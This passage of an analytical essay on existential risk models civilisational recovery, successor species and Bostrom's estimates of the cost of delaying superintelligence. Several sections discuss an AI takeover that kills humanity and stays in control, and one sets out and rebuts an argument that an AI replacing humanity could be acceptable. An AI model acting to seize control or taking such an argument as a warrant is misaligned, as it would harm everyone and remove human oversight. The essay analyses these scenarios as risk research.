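Her main estimate, a 97 to 99.99 percent chance of recovery, comes from the middle row, which is based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived. That leaves a 0.01 to 3 percent chance of permanent stagnation. The top row, which gives a much lower chance of recovery, deserves little weight because at that extinction rate *Homo sapiens* would have had less than a one in a million chance of lasting the 200,000 years it has.

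A bigger problem is that the formula assumes recovery is always possible and only takes time. If there is a one in ten chance that survivors could never rebuild industry, the probability of recovery can't exceed 90 percent, however long they have. Rodriguez has since come to think stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years. She hasn't published a new figure.

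### What survivors would inherit

Knowledge is probably the survivors' greatest advantage. Rodriguez counts about 80,000 libraries in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where paper lasts for centuries. Survivors could also copy objects they found. Inventors needed 200 to 300 years to perfect the precision metal screw, but someone who found one in a ruined workshop could use it to cut more.

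People can lose a skill even when examples of it survive. Builders largely stopped using concrete after the Romans and didn't master it again until 1824, even though they could study the Pantheon. The precedent is imperfect because the Romans left no equivalent of a modern library. But skills that people normally learn by practice are hard to learn from books, and a small population has fewer pupils who might surpass their teachers.

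However, the survivors would have less easily accessible coal and oil, and poorer ores. They could burn charcoal, dam rivers and melt down scrap from abandoned cities, so Rodriguez expects what the old civilisation left behind to more than make up for the missing resources, at least for the first one or two recoveries.

Commenters on her post disagree widely. One thinks hunter-gatherers could rebuild industry in about 200 years, taking a century to reach something like ancient Athens and another to work through the old manuals. Another worries that expensive fuel and minerals would slow growth so much that population kept pace with it. Extra output would then feed more people at the same low standard of living, and the economy might never take off. This possibility matters more than a slower recovery, because a society in that trap could stay there until it died out.

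### Why recovery is not yet success

A society that recovers still has to get through the transition its predecessor failed to complete. Suppose every attempt has the same probabilities: 0.3 for full success, 0.3 for partial success, 0.2 for extinction and 0.2 for a collapse from which people rebuild. The chance of eventual full success is then 0.3 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.375, as before.

Now suppose the chance of full success falls by a third at each new attempt, from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.133 and so on, while partial success becomes correspondingly more likely. The chance of eventual full success becomes

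0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2² × 0.133 + … = 0.3 / (1 − 0.2 × 2/3) ≈ 0.346

| | Same odds every time | Worsening odds |
|---|---|---|
| Eventual full success | 0.375 | 0.346 |
| Eventual partial success | 0.375 | 0.404 |
| Eventual extinction | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Full success given a delay (q) | 0.375 | 0.231 |

The overall chance of success hardly changes, because four in five attempts never lead to a second. But q falls by more than a third, and so does the value of a delay.

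The chance of rebuilding also affects q. Suppose the odds are the same at every attempt, but the 0.2 now covers all collapses, including those from which nobody recovers. If people rebuild after 97 percent of collapses, the low end of Rodriguez's headline range, q is 0.36. If they rebuild after only half, it is 0.17. So if her estimates are right, whether people would rebuild is less of a concern than how the next attempt would go.

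It might go worse partly because a brutal collapse could change people's values. A commenter under Rodriguez's post suggests that trusting people might be more likely to die, and that a recovered society could build its worse values permanently into AI. Given this and the resource problems, the commenter guesses that a global catastrophe would reduce humanity's long-term potential by about 10 percent. On that view, q would be about nine-tenths of the chance of success without a collapse.

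### A chain of rises and falls

In *An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* (2023), a forum writer who posts as Arepo presents a model for calculating such odds in more detail. The model divides the future into seven states, and civilisation moves between them with fixed probabilities that users choose. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| State | Description | What comes next |
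|---|---|---|
| Pre-industrial | Technology from before the industrial revolution | Industrial 90%, extinction 10% |
| Industrial | Factories, but no weapons able to wreck civilisation | Future perils 95%, extinction 5% |
| Current perils | The world since 1945, with nuclear weapons | Multiplanetary 60%, pre-industrial 30%, extinction 10% |
| Future perils | A rebuilt civilisation with similarly dangerous technology | Multiplanetary 40%, pre-industrial 50%, extinction 10% |
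| Multiplanetary | At least two isolated settlements that can each survive alone | Interstellar 90%, extinction 10% |
| Interstellar | Settlements around at least two stars, or equal security by other means | Final |
| Extinction | | Final |

Let F be the chance of reaching the interstellar state from future perils. Civilisation can get there directly, or collapse and climb back for another try:

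F = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95 × F

This gives F ≈ 0.63. A pre-industrial society has a chance of 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.63, or about 0.54, and today's world has a chance of 0.54 + 0.3 × 0.54, or about 0.70. A collapse to pre-industrial life would therefore lower the chance by 0.16, which is 23 percent of the reduction extinction would cause.

An earlier version of the model had only one perilous state, so every civilisation that reached it faced the same odds. Arepo separated the present period from later ones for three reasons. A rebuilt civilisation would have to start its dangerous period from the beginning and survive its own version of the Cuban missile crisis. It would lack most of the fossil fuels that powered the first industrial revolution. But it would have at least one catastrophe to learn from, which might make it more careful. If later perilous periods in the example had the same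 odds as the current one, the loss from a collapse would be only about 15 percent of the loss from extinction.

Arepo also dropped a state in which survivors struggle to stay alive after a disaster, because Rodriguez had concluded that humanity would almost certainly get through it. In more elaborate versions, the odds depend on how many collapses have already happened, or on how far civilisation has got through its dangerous period. In the latter, even an economic depression can raise the risk. If the risk of collapse is 0.2 percent a year, losing ten years of progress adds about 2 percentage points.

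The chain has no state for a civilisation that survives but stays stuck in a bad condition, such as tyranny. A tyranny that never leaves Earth eventually counts as extinction, and one that spreads to other stars counts as reaching the best state. The 0.70 is therefore the probability of long-term survival, and the probability of full success could be much lower.

*Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse* (MichaelA, 2020) proposed a project of this kind, and a commenter, Michael Wiebe, objected that the assumptions would almost entirely determine the results. His objection applies to the 0.70 above. MichaelA replied that it could still be worth collecting estimates from several experts and finding out which disagreements affect the answer most. Here, a 20-point change in the odds during future perils raised the relative loss from a collapse by half, so those odds deserve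 more attention than, for example, the last step from planets to stars.

### The fruit-picking argument

Arepo's point about fossil fuels is part of a broader "fruit-picking" argument. People use the most accessible resources first, as apple pickers strip the lower branches first, and need better technology to reach the rest. If civilisation collapsed, survivors would have to rebuild with simpler technology after the most accessible resources had been used. Fossil fuels are gone once burned. Copper and phosphorus still exist, but corrosion, landfill and farm runoff scatter them so widely that they are harder to recover.

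Scarcity slows progress, and slower progress means more years in which people have weapons that can destroy civilisation but no safe way past them. If the risk of collapse each year is r and the dangerous period lasts N years, then

P(getting through) = (1 − r)ᴺ

If the risk of collapse is 0.3 percent a year and the dangerous period lasts 155 years, today's civilisation, which has already survived about 80 of them, has an 80 percent chance of surviving the other 75. A civilisation rebuilt after a collapse would have to survive the full 155 years, plus however much longer scarcity made the period last. The last column of the table assumes that people always rebuild and that scarcity multiplies the length of the period again after each collapse.

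| Slowdown after each collapse | Second civilisation gets through | Second or any later one gets through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 100% |
| 1.4 times | 52% | 84% |
| 4 times | 16% | 16% |
| 16 times | 0.06% | 0.06% |

Later attempts make up for much of the loss if the slowdown is mild. With a fourfold slowdown, however, the third civilisation would face nearly 2,500 dangerous years and its chances would be negligible, so even an almost certain recovery could be worth little.

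One critic of the argument replied online that the apple tree illustrates the wrong problem, because bare lower branches make it harder to rebuild tall ladders, but a civilisation that has rebuilt them can reach as high as the last one did. If so, depletion would reduce the chance of recovery without making success after recovery any less likely. That seems right for resources that matter mainly at the start, such as shallow coal, if a rebuilt society can run on nuclear and solar power. It is less convincing for metals that an advanced economy keeps needing in large amounts.

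The critic also thought the formula expressed a different argument, in which repeated catastrophes keep setting civilisation back whether or not resources run out. The first row of the table supports this. Even with no slowdown, the second civilisation's chance is 17 points lower than today's, only because it has to live through the first 80 years again. How much further scarcity lowers the chance depends on the size of the slowdown, which nobody has measured.

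### Simulations that assume recovery

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulated repeated collapse over 1,000 years in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*. They took ten scenarios from a 2024 paper with the same main title and ran each one 200 times with slightly different inputs. Their main measure is the "duty cycle", the share of time that civilisation is active rather than collapsed or recovering.

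Each simulated civilisation starts with a stock of resources and uses a fixed amount every year. It collapses when the stock runs out or when a random hazard strikes. It then loses some of its technology and lies dormant for a few decades, after which the model restores part of the original stock and the cycle starts again.

In seven of the ten scenarios, civilisation collapsed in every run. It was active 38 to 91 percent of the time in those seven, and at least 99 percent of the time in the other three. One scenario, "Big Brother is Watching", about an authoritarian state short of resources, averaged nearly ten collapses per run.

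Simple arithmetic reproduces some of these results. In the "Ouroboros" scenario, a civilisation starts with 800 units of resources and uses 1.3 a year, so it collapses after about 615 years. It lies dormant for 70 years, gets back 35 percent of its original stock, and runs out again around year 900. It therefore collapses twice and is active 86 percent of the time, compared with about two collapses and 87 percent in the simulations. In two other scenarios, "Golden Age" and "Out of Eden", civilisations use no resources and face no hazards, so they can't collapse.

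Blanco and colleagues say that the values governing collapse and recovery are internally consistent assumptions, not measurements. Some are surprising. "Living with the Land", which they describe as a low-impact society, uses up its resources faster than any of the other nine, which gives it the lowest duty cycle. We can infer little from this about whether a real low-impact society would be fragile.

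The model also can't be used to judge whether civilisation would recover, because it assumes that recovery follows every collapse and has no state for extinction. It can't be used to measure the value of saving knowledge directly either, because the share of technology that survives a collapse has almost no effect on the results. Technology in the model doesn't help people find resources or rebuild faster. Blanco and colleagues still argue for seed vaults and stores of knowledge, on the grounds that these would raise the share of resources restored after a collapse.

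When they varied one input at a time, that share and the rate of resource use generally made the most difference. They suggest that using fewer resources may be at least as important for avoiding collapse as reducing existential hazards. But in the model, a hazard can at worst cause a collapse, and civilisation is certain to recover from it. If each of Big Brother's ten collapses also had a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, humanity would have only a 60 percent chance of surviving them all.

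## Whether another species or AI could take humanity's place

If a catastrophe killed every human, apes, crows and octopuses might survive, and their descendants could have hundreds of millions of years to evolve. Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that began on Earth. By that definition, if one of those descendant species eventually built cities and computers, the catastrophe would have caused only a very long delay, even though *Homo sapiens* would still be extinct.

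### Tonn's test

Tonn (2007), in *Futures sustainability*, asks whether life on Earth might do better without us. Success, for Tonn, means that life from Earth settles somewhere outside the solar system before the Sun destroys the planet. Some people are so disgusted by the damage humans do to other species that they think we deserve to die out. Tonn tests whether our extinction would help the rest of life, using three probabilities:

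- **h:** humans avoid extinction and succeed.
- **e:** intelligent life evolves again if humans die out.
- **s:** the new species succeeds, if one evolves.

Human extinction costs life on Earth nothing if

e × s ≥ h

and it improves the odds if e × s is strictly greater. Tonn thinks this is very unlikely. A new species might be wiser than us but could just as easily be worse, so s should be close to h, and e is certainly less than one. To favour extinction, someone would have to believe that humans will probably fail, that intelligence has a decent chance of evolving again, and that the newcomers would do far better than we would. Tonn finds the last of these especially hard to justify.

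That is a good answer to people who would welcome extinction, but it doesn't tell us how bad extinction would be. The product e × s plays the same role as q, the chance of eventual success after a delay. If s equals h, human extinction loses a fraction 1 − e of what it would lose if nobody ever replaced us. With e at 0.95 the loss is 5 percent, and with e at 0.10 it is 90 percent. (Like Arepo's interstellar state, Tonn's success could include a tyranny.)

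### How long would the wait be?

One optimistic estimate of e starts from the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. Humans appeared 66 million years later, so suppose intelligence takes that long to evolve on average, and that catastrophes of this size also strike every 66 million years on average. Intelligence then has an even chance of arriving before the next catastrophe. The estimate therefore doubles the average wait to 132 million years. If the wait has a constant chance of ending each year, and the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, the chance that no successor appears is

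e^(−1000/132) ≈ 0.0005

or about 0.05 percent. (In this formula e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not Tonn's probability.)

The doubling is a mistake, though a cautious one. If intelligence has the same chance of appearing every year, a catastrophe has no accumulated progress to destroy, so the average wait stays at 66 million years. The 66-million-year estimate is a more serious problem. If the true average is 10 billion years, the same formula gives e^(−0.1), or a 90 percent chance that nobody ever replaces us.

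The answer also depends on how long the Earth remains suitable for complex life. A billion years is a common estimate, but the climate might become too hostile for an intelligent species much sooner.

| Average wait | No successor in 100 million years | In 500 million years | In 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 million years | 47% | 2% | 0.05% |
| 1 billion years | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 10 billion years | 99% | 95% | 90% |

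The average time a technological species takes to evolve is hard to measure from Earth's history, partly because it is unclear when to start counting. A mass extinction about 250 million years ago killed roughly 96 percent of species, and we know of no technological species that evolved in the next 185 million years.

A deeper difficulty is that only planets where intelligence evolved have observers. Imagine a million planets that each stay habitable for a billion years, where intelligence would take a trillion years to evolve on average. It would appear on about a thousand of them. Their inhabitants would all find that it took less than a billion years, and if they treated their own history as typical, they would underestimate the average by a factor of a thousand or more.

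Our history is therefore only weak evidence about the average wait for intelligence. Suppose someone starts with even odds between an average of 132 million years and one of 10 billion. Among planets where intelligence arrives in time, an arrival after 66 million years is about 4.7 times as likely if the shorter average is correct. That moves the odds to 82 to 18 in favor of the shorter average. The chance of no successor within a billion years is then about 16 percent, which is still some 300 times the optimistic estimate, even though the person now thinks the shorter average is much more likely.

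Some philosophers would update further, using the "self-indication assumption" that we should favour theories in proportion to the number of observers they imply. Fast evolution produces more observers, so in this example the chance of no successor drops from 16 percent to about 2 percent. However, as Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, the same assumption makes it almost certain, without any astronomical evidence, that the universe is enormous or infinite.

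### Was intelligence a hard step?

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared when the Earth was about 4.5 billion years old, and that the Sun's main lifetime is about 10 billion years. It is odd that these times are so similar, because evolution and the burning of stars are unrelated processes.

Carter considered how long intelligence would usually take to evolve. If it usually took far less time than a star's lifetime, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If the two times were about the same, that would be a strange coincidence. But if intelligence usually took far longer, most planets would never produce it, and the few that did would tend to produce it late. Carter chose the last explanation and concluded that human evolution must have included one or more "hard steps". His later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines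 such a step as one that is "against the odds within the allowed time".

If evolution needs n hard steps, the chance of completing them all by time t grows roughly as tⁿ. On planets where all of them do happen, the habitable time left afterwards averages

T / (n + 1)

where T is the whole habitable period. With T at 5.2 billion years and one billion left, n is about four. Carter originally proposed only one or two steps because he thought that the Earth had several billion years left.

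Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turned the argument into a statistical model of four transitions: the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. For each, they allowed average waits from the length of a bacterial cell division to ten billion billion years, giving every order of magnitude equal weight. They updated on the fossil record, correcting for the fact that we could only observe a history in which every transition happened. With three or four transitions in the model, over 99 percent of the probability went to rates at which Earth had less than a 1 percent chance of ever producing intelligence.

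The result depends heavily on those enormous upper limits. Once a wait is much longer than the Earth's lifetime, we can't use the fossil record to estimate how much longer, so the starting assumptions determine the estimate. In the three-transition version, capping each average wait at 40 billion years would put 10 percent of the probability on rates that gave Earth a better than 10 percent chance. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a cap is unreasonably low, given how little anyone knows about these processes.

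But their figure covers the whole path from lifeless chemistry to language, and any animals that outlived us would already be most of the way along it. A successor descended from monkeys wouldn't need life to begin again, so its chances would be the same even if the origin of life was a one-in-a-trillion accident. The value of e depends on whether the final step, from clever animals to a technological species, is itself hard.

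There are reasons to think human-like intelligence is unlikely to evolve again. The biologist Ernst Mayr argued that of about 50 billion species that have lived on Earth, only one evolved it. Large brains use a lot of energy, and animals that have them need years of parental care. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) considers symbolic language as a possible bottleneck alongside the genetic code. Surviving animals would already have the genetic code, but they would still have to evolve language.

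Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, argue that there may have been no hard steps. They think Carter overlooked the simple explanation that we arrived late because the early Earth could not support us. People need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere long term, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about 400 million years, the last 9 percent of Earth's history. Open fires need even more, about 88 percent.

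They also question whether a step that seems to have happened once must have been unlikely. Other lineages may have taken it and died out without a trace, or the first species to take it may have filled the niche and kept others out. Crows use tools, wolves follow another animal's gaze, and the Neanderthals may have died out because of us. If human dominance is what prevents a second intelligent species, removing humans would reopen the niche.

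In Popular Science's *New theory ups the odds that intelligent aliens exist*, Mills said that he hopes humanity endures, but if it doesn't, "I would be happy that the Earth got another chance." A successor would inherit an oxygen-rich atmosphere, which took billions of years to form. Humans appeared about 400 million years after that atmosphere formed. If that is a fair guide to the average wait for a successor, the chance that none appears in the next billion years is e^(−2.5), or about 8 percent.

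That 400 million years also comes from a single history, so the selection problem remains. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried a version of their model in which land vertebrates and intelligence became possible only once oxygen was high. Faster rates became more plausible, but the model still put over 60 percent of the probability on rates that gave intelligence less than a one in a trillion chance. Mills and colleagues claim only to offer a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have refuted it. Their case removes a reason for thinking e is tiny, but it doesn't show that e is large.

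Syfy reports a more moderate result from the astronomer David Kipping, whose analysis favours rare over common intelligence by only 3 to 2. If "rare" meant that e is close to zero and "common" close to one, e would be about 0.4. But Kipping was imagining a rerun of Earth's history, and a successor that started from living mammals should have better odds.

A high e could also mean a lower s. If intelligence evolves easily, it has probably evolved on many other planets, yet we see no sign of it. The economist Robin Hanson proposed that a "Great Filter", one or more very unlikely steps, stops dead matter from turning into a civilisation that spreads across the galaxy. If evolution isn't the filter, the unlikely step may come after a species develops technology. That would lower both s and h, so the comparison between us and our successors might not change much. The evidence for a filter is also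 weak, since astronomers have searched only a small part of the sky.

### Why the cause of extinction matters

The chance of a successor depends on what else the catastrophe kills. A virus that infected only humans would leave chimpanzees alive, whose ancestors separated from ours about 7 million years ago. Chimpanzees might never develop technology, but they would have a head start and nearly all of the time Earth remains habitable.

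An asteroid would probably leave much less. The one that struck 66 million years ago killed almost every land animal heavier than about 25 kilograms, so a similar impact would probably kill the great apes, and any successor to humanity might have to evolve from small mammals. A disaster that killed everything except microbes would be worse still, because evolution would have to repeat several steps that may each be hard. If each step takes 10 billion years on average, the chance of completing one within a billion years is about 10 percent, while the chance of completing two is about 0.5 percent and the chance of completing three is about 0.015 percent.

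A hostile AI that killed everyone and then stayed in control could prevent any rival from evolving, however many animals it spared. If it broke down soon afterwards, the animals would have the same chance of evolving into a successor as after any other disaster that killed only people. The values of e below are invented for illustration, and the last column assumes that a successor would have the same odds of success as humanity.

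| Cause of human extinction | What survives | e | Share of the long-run value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus that infects only humans | Apes and all other animals | 0.8 | 20% |
| Large asteroid | Small animals | 0.5 | 50% |
| Near-sterilisation of the Earth | Microbes | 0.01 | 99% |
| AI that remains in control | Whatever the AI permits | 0 | 100% |

The possibility of a replacement for humanity can change which risks take priority. Experts in the forecasting tournament gave a median probability of extinction three times as high for AI as for engineered pathogens. If the AI stayed in control and produced nothing of value, and the pathogens spared other animals, the expected loss from AI would be fifteen times that from pathogens. For a forecaster who thinks intelligence almost never evolves twice, the ratio would stay close to three to one.

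A successor might also face worse odds than we do, because the fruit-picking argument applies to it too. Some coal and oil would form again over tens of millions of years, but nothing would replace the uranium we had used. The successor could also cause its own extinction. On the person-affecting view, a successor would make little difference, because everyone alive at the time of the catastrophe would still be dead.

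### Would a successor want what we want?

Tonn's test counts any success equally, whoever achieves it. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that we should prefer a future shaped by humans. The values we would hold after careful reflection probably depend partly on human culture and the structure of human brains, so our descendants are more likely to share them than another species is.

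If v is the value of a successor's success as a fraction of ours, human extinction loses no expected value only if e × s × v ≥ h. If s equals h and v is 0.5, extinction loses at least half of the future's expected value, even if a successor is certain to evolve. But v is hard to estimate. Another mammal would probably love its young and enjoy company, and someone who cares about welfare in general might see no reason to expect its civilisation to be worse than ours. It is harder to guess how good a civilisation of intelligent octopuses would be.

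Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that the possibility of a successor also matters to people who expect the human future to be bad. Suppose a pessimist values humanity's spread into space at −10 and another species' spread at −20. If that species has a 60 percent chance of replacing us, human extinction has an expected value of −12, which is worse than −10, so even the pessimist should want us to survive. For an optimist, a possible successor usually makes extinction less bad, unless the successor is likely to do more harm than good.

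### AI as the successor

An AI that replaced humanity would already be running the world, so it wouldn't need millions of years to evolve. Some utilitarians therefore argue that an AI takeover differs greatly from an asteroid strike, which might leave no civilisation at all. A takeover would still leave one, perhaps spreading across the galaxy and full of minds with experiences and preferences. If those minds can live good lives, an impartial utilitarian has no reason to value them less because they aren't human.

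According to this argument, killing everyone alive would be terrible, but it would not necessarily destroy all later value. AI would replace humanity much as one generation ordinarily succeeds another, when everyone alive eventually dies and other people take over. On this view, anyone who wants to delay AI for the sake of the far future needs evidence that an AI civilisation would be worth less than a human one, and without it is simply favouring their own species.

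One reply is that the AI systems might not be conscious, as in Bostrom's example of an unconsummated future. But many people who worry about AI also think consciousness depends on how a system processes information rather than what it is made of, so they can't easily assume that machines will lack it.

Critics also reject the comparison between AI replacing humanity and one generation replacing another. Children inherit our genes and grow up in our culture, so they care about much of what we care about, while an AI willing to kill us evidently doesn't. Defenders answer that an AI's values needn't be alien, because developers train AI systems on human writing and shape their behaviour. They add that we know too little to say whether an AI civilisation would be better or worse than ours.

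But uncertainty is a poor reason to treat the two as equal. A human civilisation contains many people who want others to live well and can use new technology to bring that about. An AI takeover selects for systems willing to override human interests. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that a misaligned AI might create vast numbers of digital minds to do its work and not care whether they suffered. They think that, on nearly every moral view, a future guided by human values would be better than one guided by arbitrary values.

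Other critics say that they value humanity's survival for its own sake, or that we have obligations to past and future people that we can't hand over to machines. Both positions are coherent, but neither is impartial utilitarianism, so critics who hold them concede part of the original point.

Even someone who accepts these replies needn't value an AI takeover at zero. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the systems are conscious and, if so, a 30 percent chance that they build something as good as full success. The takeover is then worth 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, on a scale where an empty universe is worth 0 and full success is worth 1. An additional 10 percent chance of suffering as bad as full success is good would lower the value to 0.05, and a 20 percent chance would lower it to −0.05, slightly worse than an empty universe.

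## What delay costs: Bostrom's estimates of 2003 and 2026

A government or company that holds back a technology is thinking of a delay of years or decades, far less than the hundreds of millions of years a successor species might take to appear. Bostrom has estimated the losses from such a delay twice, with results that look very different. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) mainly takes the impersonal view, on which safety matters far more than speed. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (February 2026) takes the person-affecting view and often favours waiting only months or a few years.

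### One percentage point for ten million years

The 2003 paper starts from the energy that stars radiate into space unused. Bostrom takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, to contain about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, 10²³ people could be alive at once. A century has about three billion seconds, so if each person lives for a century, every second of delay would mean some thirty trillion fewer lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be closer to 10²⁹ lives a second.

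These figures seem to call for the greatest possible haste. But the future they come from is so long that a delay removes only a tiny part of it. Suppose the stars stay usable for T years and civilisation would benefit from them at a steady rate. A delay of D years then loses a fraction D/T of the value, while a cut in existential risk of Δ gains a fraction Δ. The delay is worthwhile if

D < Δ × T

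Galaxies last for billions of years, so setting T at one billion is cautious. With Δ at one percentage point, the break-even delay is then ten million years, which Bostrom gives as a lower bound. This figure is also cautious because it counts a loss from delay even in futures where civilisation would have failed anyway. If the chance of success is 0.38, as in the earlier example, the break-even delay rises to 26 million years.

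The phrase has since changed meaning. A forum encyclopedia entry, *astronomical waste*, notes that writers usually use it to mean the loss from extinction or a flawed future, not the loss from delay.

Stars burning out account for only part of that loss. The expansion of the universe also carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts this loss at about one part in five billion a year. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A spacecraft leaving today at almost the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to about 16.5 billion light years away. On a map that expands along with the galaxies, that limit moves inwards by one light year each year, so the reachable volume shrinks each year by 3 parts in 16.5 billion, or 1 in 5.5 billion. At Ord's rate, a century's delay would lose one fifty-millionth of the future, and reducing existential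 risk by one percentage point would make up for a delay of fifty million years.

### When to stop waiting

The exchange rate applies only if waiting makes the future safer, but another catastrophe may kill everyone in the meantime. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that superintelligence could reduce most other risks, so delaying it leaves people exposed for longer to dangers such as synthetic biology. Delay therefore tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the other risks combined, and to raise it otherwise.

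A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom cites, turns this into a rule. Let h be the yearly chance that something other than AI causes extinction, and a(t) the chance that a launch in year t goes well. The overall chance of success is

e^(−ht) × a(t)

Each further year of waiting shrinks the first factor and raises the second. The best time to launch comes when the two effects cancel, which happens when

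a′ / a = h

In words, launch when the proportional improvement in safety has slowed to the background hazard. If the risk of a failed launch, p, falls at a steady rate r, the rule becomes

p = h / (h + r)

If the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year and AI risk falls by 10 percent a year (r is about 0.105), the acceptable risk at launch is 0.9 percent. A world where AI risk starts at 20 percent should wait 29 years, which raises its chance of success from 0.80 to 0.96.

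Binder counts every background disaster as extinction, which can lead us to launch more than a decade too early if some disasters are recoverable. Suppose there is also a 0.5 percent chance each year of a collapse. If we count collapses as extinctions, h rises to 0.6 percent, the acceptable AI risk rises to 5.4 percent, and the best wait falls from 29 years to 12. But if survivors would still have a 0.80 chance of eventual success, a collapse is less than a fifth as bad as extinction, the acceptable risk is 1.8 percent, and the best wait is 23 years.

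The rule also shows why rivals may launch earlier than is good for everyone else. A government that fears nuclear attack might put the yearly risk to its own survival at 1 percent, and would then accept an AI risk of almost 9 percent. If researchers published a technique that cut the risk from 12 percent to 6, that government would launch, even though humanity would do better to wait until the risk was below 1 percent.

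### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom had already noted in 2003 that the person-affecting view gives a less clear answer. If nobody alive today will live to see the stars settled, extinction would deprive each person of about 40 years of life, a disaster comparable to poverty and disease. If some people alive today might live that long, speed also matters, because they have to survive until the technology arrives.

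Bostrom returns to the question of delay in 2026, arguing that superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure ageing and most illnesses.

The simplest version offers two choices, to launch at once or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left (global life expectancy is roughly 73, and the median age is a little over 30). With it, Bostrom assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

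(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so x must be below about 97 percent. If life afterwards is also twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6 percent.

Almost all of that comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. It also depends on valuing the year 3000 as much as next year. Discounting future years at 3 percent a year shrinks the 1,400 years to the equivalent of about 33 and the 40 years to about 18, so the limit drops to 44 percent. That is still a high risk, but a person who starts at 50 percent would now refuse an offer they would easily accept without discounting.

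### How long people alive today should wait

The next model lets the risk fall while people wait. It asks for the launch date that maximises the life expectancy of people alive now, who face a yearly death rate of m₀ = 1/40 before a launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The answer is to launch as soon as the risk of catastrophe has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

This is very close to Binder's formula. The main difference is that the hazard of waiting is the ordinary death rate, 2.5 percent a year, instead of Binder's 0.1 percent annual risk of extinction. If safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, the acceptable risk is 18.6 percent instead of 0.9 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, people who care only about those now alive should wait 8 months, and people who care only about humanity's long-run success should wait 29 years, even if they agree about every fact.

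Here are some of the waits Bostrom reports, by today's risk and by how fast safety work reduces it.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
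| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper gives 14.3 years for the 95 percent entry in the second row. A commenter on Bostrom's forum version spotted the mistake, and the formula confirms 31.4.)

In the model, the optimal wait is short when safety progress is very fast, because the work is soon done. It can also be short when progress is very slow, because the safety gained by waiting doesn't make up for the deaths in the meantime. Long waits are optimal at intermediate rates of progress. If the starting risk is 99 percent and there is no progress, the optimal choice is never to launch.

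Bostrom then adds three complications in turn: a discount of 3 percent a year, a life afterwards that is twice as good, and diminishing returns to extra years. The last reflects the fact that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. With risk falling by 10 percent a year, the best waits are:

| Assumptions | 20% risk today | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
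| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| With discounting and a better life | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| With all three | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The results vary less here than when progress is slow. If the risk starts at 80 percent and falls by only 1 percent a year, the same four sets of assumptions give waits of 14, 76, 27 and 32 years. Bostrom concludes that the complications don't overturn the basic pattern, which is fair for most of the table. But the people who most want a long pause tend to believe in high risk and slow progress, and in that case the length of the wait depends heavily on how much one values a distant year of life.

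### Why the pause should come late

The pace of safety work will probably vary. Until someone can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), researchers can study only weaker systems. Once AGI exists, they can test it directly and use it to speed up their work. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at that point, followed by diminishing returns.

In one of the eight scenarios, AGI becomes available in five years, and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. Once AGI is available, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for about four months, 25 percent for a year, 5 percent for five years, and 2 percent after that. The best pause after AGI becomes available is 9 months if today's risk is 20 percent, 1.3 years if it is 50 percent, and 5 years if it is 95 percent.

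If the decision-maker can also speed up the first stage, doing so is often optimal in the model. In the 50 percent case, the best plan is to reach AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. The launch would come 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have become available. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The launch carries an existential risk of about 20 percent after the full five years of early safety work, and about 26 percent without them. On the person-affecting view, the ordinary deaths during those five years outweigh the six-point reduction in risk. By Bostrom's 2003 estimate, the same reduction would justify a delay of sixty million years. A background hazard of 0.1 percent a year would reduce the benefit of waiting by about half a point, which hardly changes the comparison.

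The windfall is a plausible guess that no measurements support. In this scenario it removes almost half of the remaining risk within sixteen months, and the case for hurrying to AGI depends largely on it. If early research on weaker systems were just as productive, that case would be much weaker.

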